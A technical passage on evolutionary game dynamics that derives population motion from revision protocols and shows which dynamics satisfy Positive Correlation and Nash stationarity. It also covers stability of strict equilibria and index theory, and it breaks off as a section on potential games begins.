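Sandholm described PC in the earlier paper as the weakest monotonicity condition in the evolutionary literature, and in 2005 he said much the same of all conditions that restrict each population by a single inequality. This is fair when PC is compared with conditions that order growth rates by payoff, since they all imply PC. But PC is not weaker than weak payoff positivity, because some dynamics satisfy weak payoff positivity and violate PC.

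## Which ways of revising strategies satisfy Positive Correlation

Positive Correlation restricts how a population moves but does not explain why its members would move that way. One way to judge the condition is to derive the population's motion from rules that individuals might plausibly follow. Sandholm calls such a rule a revision protocol. For each pair of strategies i and j, it gives the rate ρ_ij at which an agent using i switches to j. This rate may depend on current payoffs and the population state. Agents reconsider only occasionally and do not forecast what others will do. These assumptions support each other, because if agents rarely switch, a strategy that does well now will probably do well for some time.

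### From individual switches to population motion

Give each of N agents an alarm clock that rings at random times, on average R times per unit of time. When the clock of an agent using strategy i rings, the agent switches to strategy j with probability ρ_ij/R, and otherwise keeps strategy i. Over a short time dt, the clocks of the Nx_i agents using strategy i ring Nx_iR dt times on average, and Nx_iρ_ij dt of these rings lead to a switch to j. The clock rate R cancels. Adding up the switches into strategy i, subtracting the switches out of it and dividing by N gives

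V_i(x) = Σ_j x_jρ_ji − x_i Σ_j ρ_ij,

or inflow minus outflow. This is only the expected motion, but Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970 that, over any fixed period, a large enough population almost certainly stays as close as one likes to the solution of this equation, provided that V is Lipschitz continuous.

Multiplying each growth rate by the strategy's payoff and adding up gives

Σ V_iF_i = Σ_i Σ_j x_iρ_ij(F_j − F_i).

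Each term on the right is the rate of switches from i to j times what each switcher gains. PC therefore requires that, whenever the population state changes, switchers gain on balance at current payoffs. If a protocol has agents switch only to strategies that earn strictly more than their own, no term is negative and the sum is zero only when nobody switches, so the protocol satisfies PC. Protocols that sometimes lead agents to worse strategies need a separate argument.

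### Copying other agents

Under an imitative protocol, an agent observes a randomly chosen member of the population and decides whether to copy. The chance of observing a user of strategy j is x_j, so ρ_ij = x_jr_ij, where r_ij is the rate of copying once the observation is made. Suppose that agents copy only those who earn more, at a rate equal to the difference in payoffs:

ρ_ij = x_j[F_j − F_i]_+.

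Here [a]_+ means a if a is positive and zero otherwise. The expected motion is then

V_i = x_i Σ_j x_j([F_i − F_j]_+ − [F_j − F_i]_+) = x_i Σ_j x_j(F_i − F_j) = x_i(F_i − F̄),

which is the replicator equation. Nobody copies an agent who earns less, so PC holds. The sum in PC is half the mean squared payoff difference between two randomly chosen agents, which is another way to write the variance of payoffs from the previous section.

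Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, explains why agents with random payoffs might copy in proportion to the payoff difference instead of always copying someone who did better. Each agent sees the action and latest payoff of one other agent and remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag looks for rules that never lower expected payoffs from one round to the next, whatever the probabilities behind the payoffs. When agents sample each other at random, this amounts to requiring that the sum in PC, calculated with expected payoffs, is never negative.

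Always copying someone who did better does not satisfy Positive Correlation. Suppose a safe action always has a payoff of 1, while a risky one has a payoff of 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, which averages 4. When users of the two actions observe each other, the safe user switches with probability 0.4 and the risky user with probability 0.6. The population therefore drifts towards the safe action, even though its average payoff is lower by 3. If agents instead copy someone who did better with probability proportional to the payoff difference, safe users switch at a rate proportional to 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 and risky users at a rate proportional to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The net flow towards the risky action is then proportional to 3, the difference in average payoffs.

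Schlag proves that a rule passes the test only if agents always choose an action they have just used or observed. The difference between the switching probabilities of an agent and the one it observes must also be proportional to the difference between their payoffs. Under the best of these rules, an agent copies someone who earned a higher payoff with probability proportional to the payoff difference, and never copies someone who earned a lower one. Payoffs must be bounded, since otherwise this probability could exceed one.

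Two simpler kinds of imitation also lead to the replicator equation. In one, agents copy whomever they observe at the rate K − F_i, where F_i is their own payoff and K is a constant above every payoff, so those who earn less copy more often. In the other, they copy at the rate F_j − K, where F_j is the observed agent's payoff and K is now below every payoff. Some agents switch to worse strategies in both cases, but the net flow from i to j is still x_ix_j(F_j − F_i), so switchers gain on balance.

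Sandholm proves PC for a broader class of imitative protocols. He requires that if strategy j earns at least as much as strategy i, the net rate of copying from any third strategy k to j is at least as high as the net rate from k to i, and conversely. Since the per-capita growth rate of strategy i is

V_i/x_i = Σ_k x_k(r_ki − r_ik),

this condition puts per-capita growth rates in the same order as payoffs. The resulting dynamics are therefore payoff monotonic in Weibull's sense, and the previous section showed that payoff monotonic dynamics satisfy PC.

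### Comparing two strategies directly

An agent need not meet a user of a strategy to consider it. Suppose that agents pick a candidate from the full list of strategies, each with the same chance, and switch only if the candidate earns more than their current strategy. If the rate is again the payoff difference, then ρ_ij = [F_j − F_i]_+ and

V_i = Σ_j x_j[F_i − F_j]_+ − x_i Σ_j [F_j − F_i]_+.

Michael Smith introduced this equation in 1984 to model drivers who change routes through a road network, and Sandholm calls it the Smith dynamic. Its revision rule differs from the imitation rule behind the replicator equation only in how agents find candidate strategies, but rare strategies grow much faster under it. In the first section's example, the strategy earning 4, with 1% of the population, gains share at a rate of 1.97 under the Smith dynamic, compared with 0.02 under the replicator equation.

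PC follows because agents switch only to better strategies. This argument depends only on the sign of the payoff difference, so Sandholm defines a family, the pairwise comparison dynamics, by requiring that ρ_ij be Lipschitz continuous and positive exactly when strategy j earns more than strategy i. An agent following such a protocol needs to know only the payoffs of the current strategy and the candidate.

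### Comparing strategies with the average

Agents might instead judge each strategy against the population average. Let every agent switch to strategy j at the rate of its excess payoff F̂_j = F_j − F̄ when that is positive, and at rate zero otherwise. The result is the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamic:

V_i = [F̂_i]_+ − x_i Σ_j [F̂_j]_+.

George Brown and John von Neumann introduced it in 1950 for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Nash used a discrete-time relative in 1951 to prove that equilibria exist. In the notation used here, his construction moves each share x_i to

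(x_i + [F̂_i]_+) / (1 + Σ_j [F̂_j]_+).

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one state unchanged, and any such state is a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists then neglected the BNN dynamic for about forty years.

Under this protocol an agent may switch to a worse strategy, because the agent's own payoff plays no part in the decision. In the first section's example, where the average payoff is 2.03, agents earning 4 switch to the strategy earning 3 at a rate of 0.97. To prove PC, note first that replacing payoffs by excess payoffs leaves the sum unchanged, since growth rates sum to zero. The average of the excess payoffs across the population, Σ x_iF̂_i, is also zero. So

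Σ V_iF_i = Σ V_iF̂_i = Σ [F̂_i]_+F̂_i − (Σ_j [F̂_j]_+)(Σ x_iF̂_i) = Σ ([F̂_i]_+)².

This sum is positive whenever some strategy earns more than average. If none does, every bracket in the BNN equation is zero and the population is at rest. In the example the sum is 1.97² + 0.97², or about 4.82, even though the second strategy earns more than average and loses share.

Sandholm extends the result to what he calls excess payoff dynamics, in which every agent switches to strategy j at a rate τ_j that depends on the excess payoffs of all strategies. He requires these rates to be Lipschitz continuous and acute, meaning that Σ τ_jF̂_j > 0 whenever some strategy earns more than average. The same calculation gives Σ V_iF_i = Σ τ_jF̂_j, so PC holds at every state that is not a Nash equilibrium.

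At a Nash equilibrium no strategy earns more than average, so acuteness does not apply directly. But together with continuity, it implies that agents do not switch to strategies that earn less than average. Suppose they switched to such a strategy i at a positive rate. If we raise the excess payoff of a strategy that earns exactly the average by a tiny amount, acuteness requires the sum of τ_jF̂_j over all strategies j to be positive. By continuity, τ_i barely changes, so the negative term τ_iF̂_i still outweighs the tiny positive one, which contradicts acuteness.

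Next, suppose that at least two strategies earn exactly the average and agents switch to one of them, i, at a positive rate. Lowering i's excess payoff by a small ε and raising that of another such strategy by ε² makes the sum roughly −ετ_i, which is again a contradiction. At a Nash equilibrium, agents can therefore choose a strategy only if it is the only one earning the average. Every strategy in use earns the average there, so everyone already uses that strategy and choosing it again changes nothing.

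The rates τ_j may be positive even for strategies that earn less than average. Sandholm constructs a protocol under which agents choose every strategy with positive probability whenever the population is away from equilibrium. PC still holds exactly, so it does not require agents to come close to choosing the best strategy. It is less realistic to assume, as these protocols do, that agents know the average payoff. Drivers can find out how long two routes take, but they seldom know the average travel time across all drivers unless a central authority publishes it.

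### Best responses

Itzhak Gilboa and Matsui proposed in 1991 that agents who reconsider switch to a strategy with the highest current payoff. If they reconsider at rate 1 and strategy k is the only best one, the population moves straight towards the corner where everyone uses k:

V(x) = e_k − x.

The sum in PC is F_k − F̄, the highest payoff minus the average. It is positive because some agents are not yet using the best strategy.

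This best response dynamic is not continuous. In the first section's coordination game, both strategies earn the same when two thirds of the population use the first one. Just below that share, agents switch to the second strategy, and the first one's growth rate is about −2/3. Just above it, agents switch to the first strategy, and its growth rate is about 1/3. At exactly two thirds, agents who reconsider may choose either strategy in any proportion, so the population can stay there or leave in either direction, immediately or after a delay. Because payoffs are equal at that state, the sum in PC is zero even if the population moves.

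When several strategies are tied for best, the best response dynamic allows more than one velocity at the same state, so Sandholm uses a version of PC adapted to this case. It multiplies each strategy's payoff by the rate at which its share of the population changes, and requires the sum of these products to equal the highest payoff minus the average payoff, whichever best response agents choose. This difference is positive at every state except a Nash equilibrium. However, the dynamic requires agents to know exactly which strategy is best, and a tiny error about the starting state can reverse the predicted direction of motion.

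### Logit choice and virtual payoffs

Random disturbances to payoffs remove the jumps. Suppose that an agent who reconsiders adds an independent random term to each strategy's payoff and then chooses the strategy with the highest total. If the random terms follow a double exponential distribution, the agent chooses strategy i with probability

y_i = e^{F_i/η} / Σ_j e^{F_j/η},

where η measures the size of the noise. The population then follows the logit dynamic, V_i = y_i − x_i. With little noise, agents almost always choose the best strategy, and with a lot of noise they choose almost evenly among all strategies.

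Logit choice violates PC because agents sometimes choose worse strategies even when everyone already uses the best one. At universal defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators earn 0 and defectors 1. With η = 1/2, agents who reconsider choose cooperation with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, so the share of cooperators grows at that rate and the sum in PC is about −0.12. The population comes to rest when about 10% cooperate, even though defectors still earn 1.1 more. *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (2018) notes that the major dynamics satisfy PC except for smoothed best response dynamics, which include logit.

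The condition holds if one replaces payoffs with what Sandholm calls virtual payoffs. For logit choice, these are

F̃_i(x) = F_i(x) − η ln x_i,

up to a constant common to all strategies. The added term is large for rare strategies. It reflects the fact that random disturbances bring more agents to a rare strategy than its few users can take away. In the example, cooperation and defection both have virtual payoffs of about 1.45 when 10% cooperate, so the population is at rest.

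The formula for y_i implies that F_i equals η ln y_i plus a constant common to all strategies. The constant drops out because growth rates sum to zero, which leaves

Σ V_iF̃_i = η Σ (y_i − x_i)(ln y_i − ln x_i).

The logarithm is increasing, so both factors in each term have the same sign. The sum is therefore positive unless y = x, in which case the population is at rest. Josef Hofbauer and Sandholm extended this result to other random disturbances in 2002. They showed that choosing the best strategy after random disturbances is equivalent to choosing a mixture y that maximises its payoff minus v(y), where v is a strictly convex function. The virtual payoffs are then F minus the gradient of v. For logit choice, v(y) = η Σ y_i ln y_i.

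In *Optimal Strategy Revision in Population Games* (2025), agents look ahead, unlike those in the other models. They choose their switch rates to maximise their payoffs over a finite period. The paper proves that strategies' growth rates correlate positively with their values over the remaining time. Growth rates need not correlate positively with current payoffs, since a strategy that earns little now may still be worth adopting if its payoff will soon rise.

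### Nash stationarity

PC guarantees that Nash equilibria are rest points, but it allows a population to stop elsewhere. The stronger condition, Nash stationarity (NS), requires the two to coincide:

V(x) = 0 exactly when x is a Nash equilibrium.

Given PC, we still need to prove that a population always moves when some agent could do better by switching. A population is at rest when the share of agents playing each strategy stays constant, even if individual agents keep switching. For example, at the even split in Hawk–Dove, agents who copy others out of dissatisfaction keep switching, but equally many switch in each direction.

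Imitative dynamics violate Nash stationarity (NS) because ρ_ij = x_j r_ij is zero whenever nobody uses strategy j. Their rest points are the restricted equilibria, which include universal cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there are no defectors to copy.

Pairwise comparison dynamics satisfy NS. If the population is at rest, the sum in PC is zero. No term in the formula for that sum can be negative, so every term is zero and no agent switches. Since agents switch at a positive rate whenever a better strategy exists, every strategy in use must be a best response. Excess payoff dynamics satisfy NS because acuteness makes the sum positive at every state that is not a Nash equilibrium, so the population cannot rest there. Under the best response dynamic, a population can stay at a state forever exactly when the state is a Nash equilibrium, though it can also leave some equilibria. When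 the noise is small, the rest points of the logit dynamic are only approximately Nash equilibria.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a share c of cooperators, the dynamics are as follows.

| Dynamic | Rate of change of c | Growth rate of defection when everyone cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | −c(1 − c)(1 + c) | 0 |
| Smith | −c(1 + c) | 2 |
| BNN | −c²(1 + c) | 2 |
| Best response | −c | 1 |
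| Logit, η = 1/2 | 1/(1 + e^{2(1 + c)}) − c | 0.98 |

At universal cooperation, defection earns 2 more than both cooperation and the average, so its share initially grows at rate 2 under both the Smith and BNN dynamics. From there, the share of cooperators falls to 1% after about 4 units of time under the Smith dynamic, but only after about 95 under BNN. When few cooperators remain, defectors earn barely more than the average, so agents under BNN, who compare strategies with the average, have little reason to switch. Under the Smith dynamic, cooperators compare their own payoff with that of defectors, which is still about 1 higher.

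*Pairwise Comparison Evolutionary Dynamics with Strategy-Dependent Revision Rates* (2021) proves that NS also holds for pairwise comparison protocols in which how often agents reconsider depends on their current strategy. Multiplying all switch rates out of a strategy by the same positive number does not change which switches occur, so the short proof above still applies. The paper states NS for any list of payoffs, not just those a game assigns to the current state, so the result also covers payoffs that take time to respond to changes in behaviour.

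### Mixing imitation with direct comparison

Imitation is too common to leave out of a theory of behaviour just because it violates NS. Sandholm shows that it does not have to be left out. Let V be an imitative dynamic and W a pairwise comparison dynamic. If agents sometimes copy others and sometimes pick a candidate from the full list, the switch rates of the two protocols add up, and so do the resulting motions:

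C(x) = aV(x) + bW(x),

where the positive numbers a and b measure how often agents use each protocol. The combined dynamic satisfies both PC and NS, however small b is.

To prove PC, suppose that C(x) is not zero. Then at least one of V(x) and W(x) is not zero. Both dynamics satisfy PC, so the sum of growth rates times payoffs is positive for at least one of them and negative for neither. The sum for C is a times the sum for V plus b times the sum for W, so it is also positive.

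For NS, first let x be a Nash equilibrium. By PC, V(x) and W(x) are both zero, so C(x) is zero too. Now let x be any other state. Since W satisfies NS, W(x) is not zero, so by PC its sum is positive. The sum for V is at least zero, so the sum for C is positive and C(x) is not zero. Imitation therefore never exactly cancels the motion that direct comparison produces.

The proof uses only that V satisfies PC and W satisfies both conditions, so an excess payoff dynamic could replace pairwise comparison. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the replicator equation has a weight of 0.99 and the Smith dynamic a weight of 0.01, defection grows at a rate of 0.02 even when everyone cooperates. Starting from there, half the population defects after about 2.5 units of time, roughly as long as it takes under the replicator equation alone when 1% defect at the start.

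A more common remedy is to add a small, constant inflow of agents who choose strategies at random, like the immigrants in Hofbauer and Sigmund's existence proof. This also removes rest points such as universal cooperation, but Sandholm points out that it violates PC near the boundary and leaves rest points that only approximate Nash equilibria. At universal defection, for instance, the inflow adds cooperators even though they earn less than defectors. Occasional direct comparison avoids this problem because under it, agents switch only when they can gain.

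Sandholm also shows that a suitable addition does not change the local stability of a Nash equilibrium if that stability can be read from the linearised equation for imitation. If agents switch to strategy j at the rate ([F̂_j]_+)^k with k greater than 1, the added motion vanishes so quickly near an equilibrium that it only slows the imitative part of the linearised equation by a constant factor.

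Nash's "mass action" interpretation requires agents who have little information and whose behaviour changes smoothly with payoffs. Pairwise comparison meets these requirements and satisfies both Positive Correlation (PC) and Nash Stationarity (NS), as does a mixture of imitation and pairwise comparison.

| Family | Example | Continuous? | Information agents need | PC | NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
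| Imitation | Replicator | Yes | One or two payoffs, and another agent's strategy | Yes | No |
| Pairwise comparison | Smith | Yes | Two payoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Excess payoff | BNN | Yes | Payoffs of strategies and the population average | Yes | Yes |
| Best response | Gilboa and Matsui's dynamic | No | Which strategy earns most | Adapted version | Adapted version |
| Perturbed best response | Logit | Yes | Payoffs of all strategies, with noise | For virtual payoffs only | Approximately |
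| Imitation with some pairwise comparison | Replicator plus Smith | Yes | Two payoffs, and sometimes another agent's strategy | Yes | Yes |

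## How much of the folk theorem Positive Correlation proves

Positive Correlation (PC) implies Claim 1 because it allows no direction of motion from a Nash equilibrium. PC is not enough for Claims 2 and 3, which hold only if populations leave states where some agents could do better. PC restricts the direction in which a population moves, but it allows the population to slow down or stop. Claim 4 depends on the direction of motion, and a slightly stronger version of PC is enough to prove most of it.

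### Populations that stop too early

Let strategy 1 always earn 1 and strategy 2 always earn 0, so that the only Nash equilibrium has everyone using strategy 1. Under the replicator equation, the share x of strategy 1 grows at the rate x(1 − x). Now slow this motion down near the even split:

dx/dt = (x − 1/2)² x(1 − x).

The sum of growth rates times payoffs is dx/dt, which is positive whenever the population moves, so PC holds. But the population is at rest at x = 1/2. If it starts with 40% on strategy 1, it takes about 360 units of time to reach 49% and never gets past 50%. This interior trajectory converges to a state where half the agents could raise their payoff by 1 by switching, so Claim 3 fails.

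The even split is not Lyapunov stable in this example, because a population that starts just above it moves away and ends up using only strategy 1. Replacing (x − 1/2)² with the distance from x to the interval between 0.4 and 0.6 gives a counterexample to Claim 2 as well. Every state in the interval is then a rest point, so if a shock moves the population from 50% to 51%, it stays at 51%. The even split is therefore Lyapunov stable, but it is not a Nash equilibrium.

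These examples are constructed, and nobody has proposed either as a model of behaviour. Agents might reconsider less often when the population is evenly divided, but there is no obvious reason for them to stop altogether. Both examples still extend to dynamics that satisfy PC in every two-strategy game, because multiplying the replicator equation by the same factor, whatever the payoffs, changes the speed of motion but not its direction.

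Nash stationarity (NS) rules out both examples by making every rest point a Nash equilibrium. It implies Claims 2 and 3, because Claim 2 is about rest points and the limit of a trajectory is always a rest point. Weak payoff positivity also rules out both examples. At every mixed state, strategy 1 is the only strategy that earns more than average, so weak payoff positivity would require its per-capita growth rate to be positive.

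A small amount of direct comparison between strategies is enough to restore NS. Adding the Smith dynamic with a weight of 0.01 to the first example adds 0.01(1 − x) to the growth rate of strategy 1. A population that starts with 40% playing strategy 1 then passes the even split and reaches 60% after about 35 units of time.

However, NS does not imply Claim 4. In the first section's coordination game, the reversed replicator equation satisfies NS because all three rest points are Nash equilibria, but it makes both strict equilibria unstable. Claim 4 needs a condition on the direction of motion, such as PC.

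### Sandholm's theorem on strict equilibria

Sandholm proves a version of Claim 4 using strong positive correlation (SPC). A dynamic satisfies SPC in a region if, for some c > 0, the correlation between growth rates and payoffs is at least c at every state in the region that is not a rest point. Geometrically, the angle between the velocity and the projected payoff vector must stay at least a fixed amount below 90 degrees. If c is 0.1, the angle can be at most about 84 degrees.

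Let e_k be a strict equilibrium, and suppose that SPC holds near it. The proof uses the function

L(x) = (e_k − x) · F(e_k) = Σ_j x_j (F_k(e_k) − F_j(e_k)).

If a small group of newcomers with the mix x joined a population where everyone uses strategy k, they would earn L(x) less on average than the others. Since e_k is a strict Nash equilibrium, L is zero at e_k and positive everywhere else.

L changes at the rate −V(x) · F(e_k). If payoffs were constant, F(e_k) would equal F(x), and PC alone would make L fall whenever the population moved. Payoffs usually vary with the state, but near e_k they are close to F(e_k), and the margin c covers the difference.

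Let u(x) be the projected payoff vector at x divided by its length. It is well defined near e_k because the payoffs there are not all equal. By continuity, e_k has a neighbourhood where u(x) differs from u(e_k) by less than c/2. Now let v be the velocity divided by its length. SPC requires v · u(x) ≥ c, and replacing u(x) with u(e_k) changes this product by less than c/2. So v · u(e_k) > c/2, and therefore

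dL/dt < −(c/2) K |V(x)| whenever V(x) ≠ 0,

where K is the length of the projected payoff vector at e_k and |V(x)| is the speed of the population.

The states with L(x) below a small number form a small region around the corner e_k. Since L never rises there, no trajectory leaves such a region, and e_k is Lyapunov stable. If e_k is also an isolated rest point, with no other rest points nearby, it is asymptotically stable. As in the proof for weakly payoff-positive dynamics, L cannot level off at a positive value, because the speed has a positive minimum away from rest points.

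The inequality also limits the total distance covered by a trajectory that starts at x near e_k to 2L(x)/(cK), so the trajectory must converge to a rest point. That point may not be e_k if there are other rest points nearby. For example, if nobody ever switches, SPC holds trivially and the strict equilibrium e_k is Lyapunov stable, but no other state converges to it. NS rules out other rest points near e_k, because a strict equilibrium has no other Nash equilibria near it.

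With two strategies, PC is enough to make a strict equilibrium Lyapunov stable, because the velocity and the projected payoff vector lie on the same line and their correlation is 1 whenever PC holds and the population moves. With more strategies, PC allows the angle between them to approach 90 degrees as the population nears e_k. The proof then fails because no single c works throughout a neighbourhood. Sandholm calls SPC a slight strengthening of PC and gives no example of a strict equilibrium that is unstable under PC alone.

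### How the equilibrium strategy can lose users

In the replicator proof of Claim 4, the share x_k of the equilibrium strategy rises along every nearby trajectory. Under SPC, x_k can fall for a while, even very close to the equilibrium.

Suppose that three strategies always earn 10, 9 and 0. The strict equilibrium is the corner where everyone uses strategy 1, and the shortfall is L = x_2 + 10x_3. Near this corner, let the population move as follows:

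- Users of strategy 3 switch to strategy 2 at rate 1.
- For each of them, four users of strategy 1 also switch to strategy 2.
- Users of strategy 2 switch to strategy 1 at rate 0.1.

For each agent who leaves strategy 3 and gains 9, four leave strategy 1 and lose 1 each, so switchers gain on balance. The correlation between growth rates and payoffs never drops below about 0.09, so SPC holds. If 1% of the population starts on strategy 3 and the rest on strategy 1, the share of strategy 1 falls from 99% to about 96% over the first 2.3 units of time. It then recovers and tends to 100%.

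L starts at 0.1 and never rises. Each percentage point of the population not using strategy 1 adds at least 0.01 to L, so at most 10% of the population can ever use the other two strategies.

Sandholm explains this geometrically. With three strategies, the states with equal L lie on parallel lines across the corner of the triangle, at right angles to the payoff vector at e_k. In the example, the line L = 0.1 runs from the state with 1% on strategy 3 to the state with 10% on strategy 2, so it lies close to the edge that joins strategies 1 and 2. A population can lower L while moving away from the corner. But as strategy 3 disappears, the population approaches that edge, where it can keep lowering L only by turning towards the corner.

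### Which dynamics satisfy SPC near strict equilibria

Sandholm proves that three families of dynamics satisfy SPC near every strict equilibrium. In each family, the population's speed near e_k is at most proportional to 1 − x_k, the share not using strategy k. He shows that the sum of each strategy's growth rate times its payoff shrinks no faster than the speed, which keeps the correlation away from zero.

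- Under monotone imitative dynamics, every strategy other than k earns distinctly less than average near e_k and shrinks at a per-capita rate bounded away from zero.
- Under excess payoff dynamics in which agents switch only to strategies that earn more than average, every switch near e_k is to strategy k, so the population heads straight for the corner.
- Under pairwise comparison dynamics, users of every other strategy switch to k at a rate bounded away from zero, and each gains at least some fixed amount.

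None of these dynamics has another rest point near e_k, so strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under all of them. The guaranteed correlation can still be small. In the example with payoffs of 10, 9 and 0, any population that uses only strategies 1 and 2 and moves towards the equilibrium does so with a correlation of about 0.09, whatever the dynamic.

Strict equilibria can be unstable if agents judge strategies by small samples instead of average payoffs. Suppose that strategy 1 always earns 1, while strategies 2 and 3 earn 2 against users of either of them and 0 against strategy 1. Everyone using strategy 1 is a strict equilibrium. At rate 1, agents reconsider by trying each strategy once against a new random opponent and adopting the one that did best. If a share q uses strategies 2 and 3, these earn only 2q on average. But an agent adopts one of them whenever at least one of the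 two trials happens to meet such a user, which has probability 2q − q². Hence

dq/dt = (2q − q²) − q = q(1 − q),

and strategies 2 and 3 take over from any positive start. PC fails as long as q is below 1/2, because the growing strategies earn less than the shrinking one.

Sandholm's theorem does not extend from strict equilibria to evolutionarily stable states (ESSs). Friedman's order-compatible dynamic from the section on Weibull's classes satisfies SPC but spirals away from an ESS. Its velocity stays within 60 degrees of the projected payoff vector, so the correlation is at least 1/2. The proof fails at a mixed equilibrium because all strategies in use there earn the same payoff. If every strategy is in use at the equilibrium, L is zero at every state and the payoff vector has no definite direction near the equilibrium.

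Stability results for mixed ESSs therefore depend on the form of the dynamic. Sandholm (2010), in *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics*, shows that every regular ESS is asymptotically stable under the best response dynamic and under broad classes of pairwise comparison and excess payoff dynamics. The pairwise comparison result requires the switching rate to depend only on the candidate strategy and the gain from switching to it. The excess payoff result requires the switching rate to a strategy to depend only on that strategy's own excess payoff. Ross Cressman had already proved a similar result for imitative dynamics, apart from degenerate cases.

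### Rest points that are not Nash equilibria

The two constructed examples satisfy SPC with c = 1 wherever payoffs differ and the population moves, so Claims 2 and 3 still fail under SPC. But under SPC, a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium cannot be asymptotically stable.

Let z be such a rest point, and suppose that SPC holds near it. Hold payoffs fixed at F(z) and define

H(x) = x · F(z),

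the average payoff that a small group with the mix x would earn in a population at z. Payoffs at z are not all equal, since z would then be a Nash equilibrium. The same continuity argument as before shows that H rises whenever the population moves near z.

Some strategy k earns more than average at z. Moving a small share ε of the population to k, drawn proportionally from the strategies in use, raises H by ε(F_k(z) − F̄(z)). If z is Lyapunov stable, a trajectory that starts at such a state close enough to z stays near z. H cannot fall back to H(z) along this trajectory, so the trajectory does not converge to z. Therefore z is not asymptotically stable.

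PC alone is enough to reach this conclusion, by a different argument. Suppose there are three strategies, all in use at z, that their payoffs at z are not all equal, and that z is asymptotically stable. Then there is a small closed curve around z that every trajectory crosses inwards. The velocity turns through 360 degrees over one circuit of this curve, while the projected payoff vector hardly changes direction, because payoffs are nearly constant near z. So at some point on the curve the velocity points directly against the projected payoff vector, which PC forbids. Index theory extends this argument to any number of strategies.

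### What index theory adds

The index of an isolated rest point is a whole number that describes the pattern of motion around it. With two strategies, a Nash equilibrium has index +1 if the population moves towards it from every available side and −1 if the population moves away from it on every side. In the coordination game, the two strict equilibria have index +1 and the mixed one has index −1 under any continuous dynamic that satisfies PC and NS. The indices of all Nash equilibria always sum to +1.

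Demichelis and Ritzberger (2000, journal version 2003), in *From evolutionary to strategic stability*, used the index to find which equilibria can be asymptotically stable under any dynamic in a broad class. They studied games between several players who adjust mixed strategies, or equivalently between several populations. McLennan (2016), in *The Index +1 Principle*, describes their two requirements for the dynamic. The first is that no player moves in a direction that lowers that player's payoff, given what the others are doing. This is weaker than PC because it permits movement that leaves payoffs unchanged. The second is NS, which requires the rest points to be exactly the Nash equilibria.

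Their theorem also covers equilibria that are not isolated. The set of Nash equilibria of a finite game consists of finitely many connected pieces, called components, each with its own index. If a component is asymptotically stable as a set, its index must equal its Euler characteristic, a number that depends only on its shape. The Euler characteristic is 1 for a point or a line segment, 0 for a circle and 2 for the surface of a ball. An isolated equilibrium is a single point, so it can be asymptotically stable only if its index is +1.

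McLennan sketches a proof in two parts. The first applies to any asymptotically stable set, whether or not the motion comes from a game. Over time, the flow squeezes a neighbourhood of the set into an ever thinner layer around it. One can then deform the flow into a map that sends the whole neighbourhood onto the set and leaves the set in place. The index does not change under this deformation, and for the final map it equals the Euler characteristic of the set.

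The second part shows that the index depends on the game, not on the dynamic. Any dynamic that meets both requirements can be gradually replaced with the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamic. As in the previous section's mixture of imitation and direct comparison, the two dynamics cannot cancel at a state that is not a Nash equilibrium. The rest points therefore stay the same throughout, and so does the index of each component.

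Demichelis and Ritzberger also noted that a dynamic that meets only the first requirement will meet both once an arbitrarily small amount of the BNN dynamic is added. If a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium were asymptotically stable under PC, its index would be +1. Adding a little BNN would leave no rest points near it, so the index there would be 0. But a small enough change in a dynamic cannot alter an index. Every asymptotically stable state under PC is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which also fills the gap in Friedman's proof for weakly compatible dynamics.

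An index of +1 does not guarantee stability. The even split in Rock–Paper–Scissors has index +1 because it is the only equilibrium, but populations spiral away from it under the replicator equation when losses exceed wins. Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*. Their main result is that finding an equilibrium of index +1 in a two-player game without degenerate ties is complete for the complexity class PPADS, which contains the problem of finding an equilibrium of any index.

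McLennan discusses a game by Dieter Balkenborg and Dries Vermeulen that shows further limits of the test. In its smallest three-player version, each player chooses one of two actions, and everyone earns 0 if all three choose the same action and 1 otherwise. The equilibria in which everyone is certain to earn 1 form a closed loop. In the only other equilibrium, each player randomises evenly and earns 3/4 on average. The loop is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation, so its index equals its Euler characteristic, which is 0. The other equilibrium must then have index +1, yet it is unstable, because players can raise their common payoff by moving away from it in some directions.

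In other games the theorem rules out asymptotic stability for every component. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens constructed a two-player game whose equilibria form a single closed loop. The loop is the only component, so its index is +1, but its Euler characteristic is 0. Because these numbers differ, the loop is not asymptotically stable under any dynamic in the class.

Demichelis and Ritzberger also connected evolution with classical refinements of Nash equilibrium. If an asymptotically stable component has a nonzero Euler characteristic, it contains a strategically stable set, a set of equilibria that survives every sufficiently small pattern of mistakes by the players. If its Euler characteristic is zero, a slight change in the dynamic can remove all rest points near it. Swinkels had earlier linked evolutionary and strategic stability under a condition that *The Simple Geometry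 of Perfect Information Games* (Demichelis, Ritzberger and Swinkels, 2002) describes as substantially stronger.

The 2002 paper applies the index test to games in which players move in turn and observe all earlier moves. In a typical game of this kind, every component has an Euler characteristic of 1. Only one component has index +1, and it contains the equilibrium found by reasoning backwards from the last move. All the others have index 0, so none can be asymptotically stable.

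### Claims and conditions

In the table, weak payoff positivity applies to dynamics of Weibull's form, and SPC needs to hold only near the state in question. "No" means a counterexample exists.

| Condition | Claim 1: Nash equilibria are at rest | Claim 2: Lyapunov stable rest points are Nash | Claim 3: interior limits are Nash | Claim 4: strict equilibria are asymptotically stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
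| PC | Yes | No, but asymptotically stable ones are | No | If isolated, with two strategies; not shown for more |
| SPC | Yes | No, but asymptotically stable ones are | No | If isolated |
| NS | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| PC and NS | Yes | Yes | Yes | With two strategies; not shown for more |
| SPC and NS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak payoff positivity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PC and weak payoff positivity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

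## When trajectories converge and when they cycle

Positive Correlation (PC) and Nash stationarity (NS) guarantee that populations approach equilibrium in potential games, where all incentives come from a single function, but they do not guarantee that trajectories converge in every game.

### Potential games

A population game is a potential game if its payoffs are the partial derivatives of one function f, the potential:

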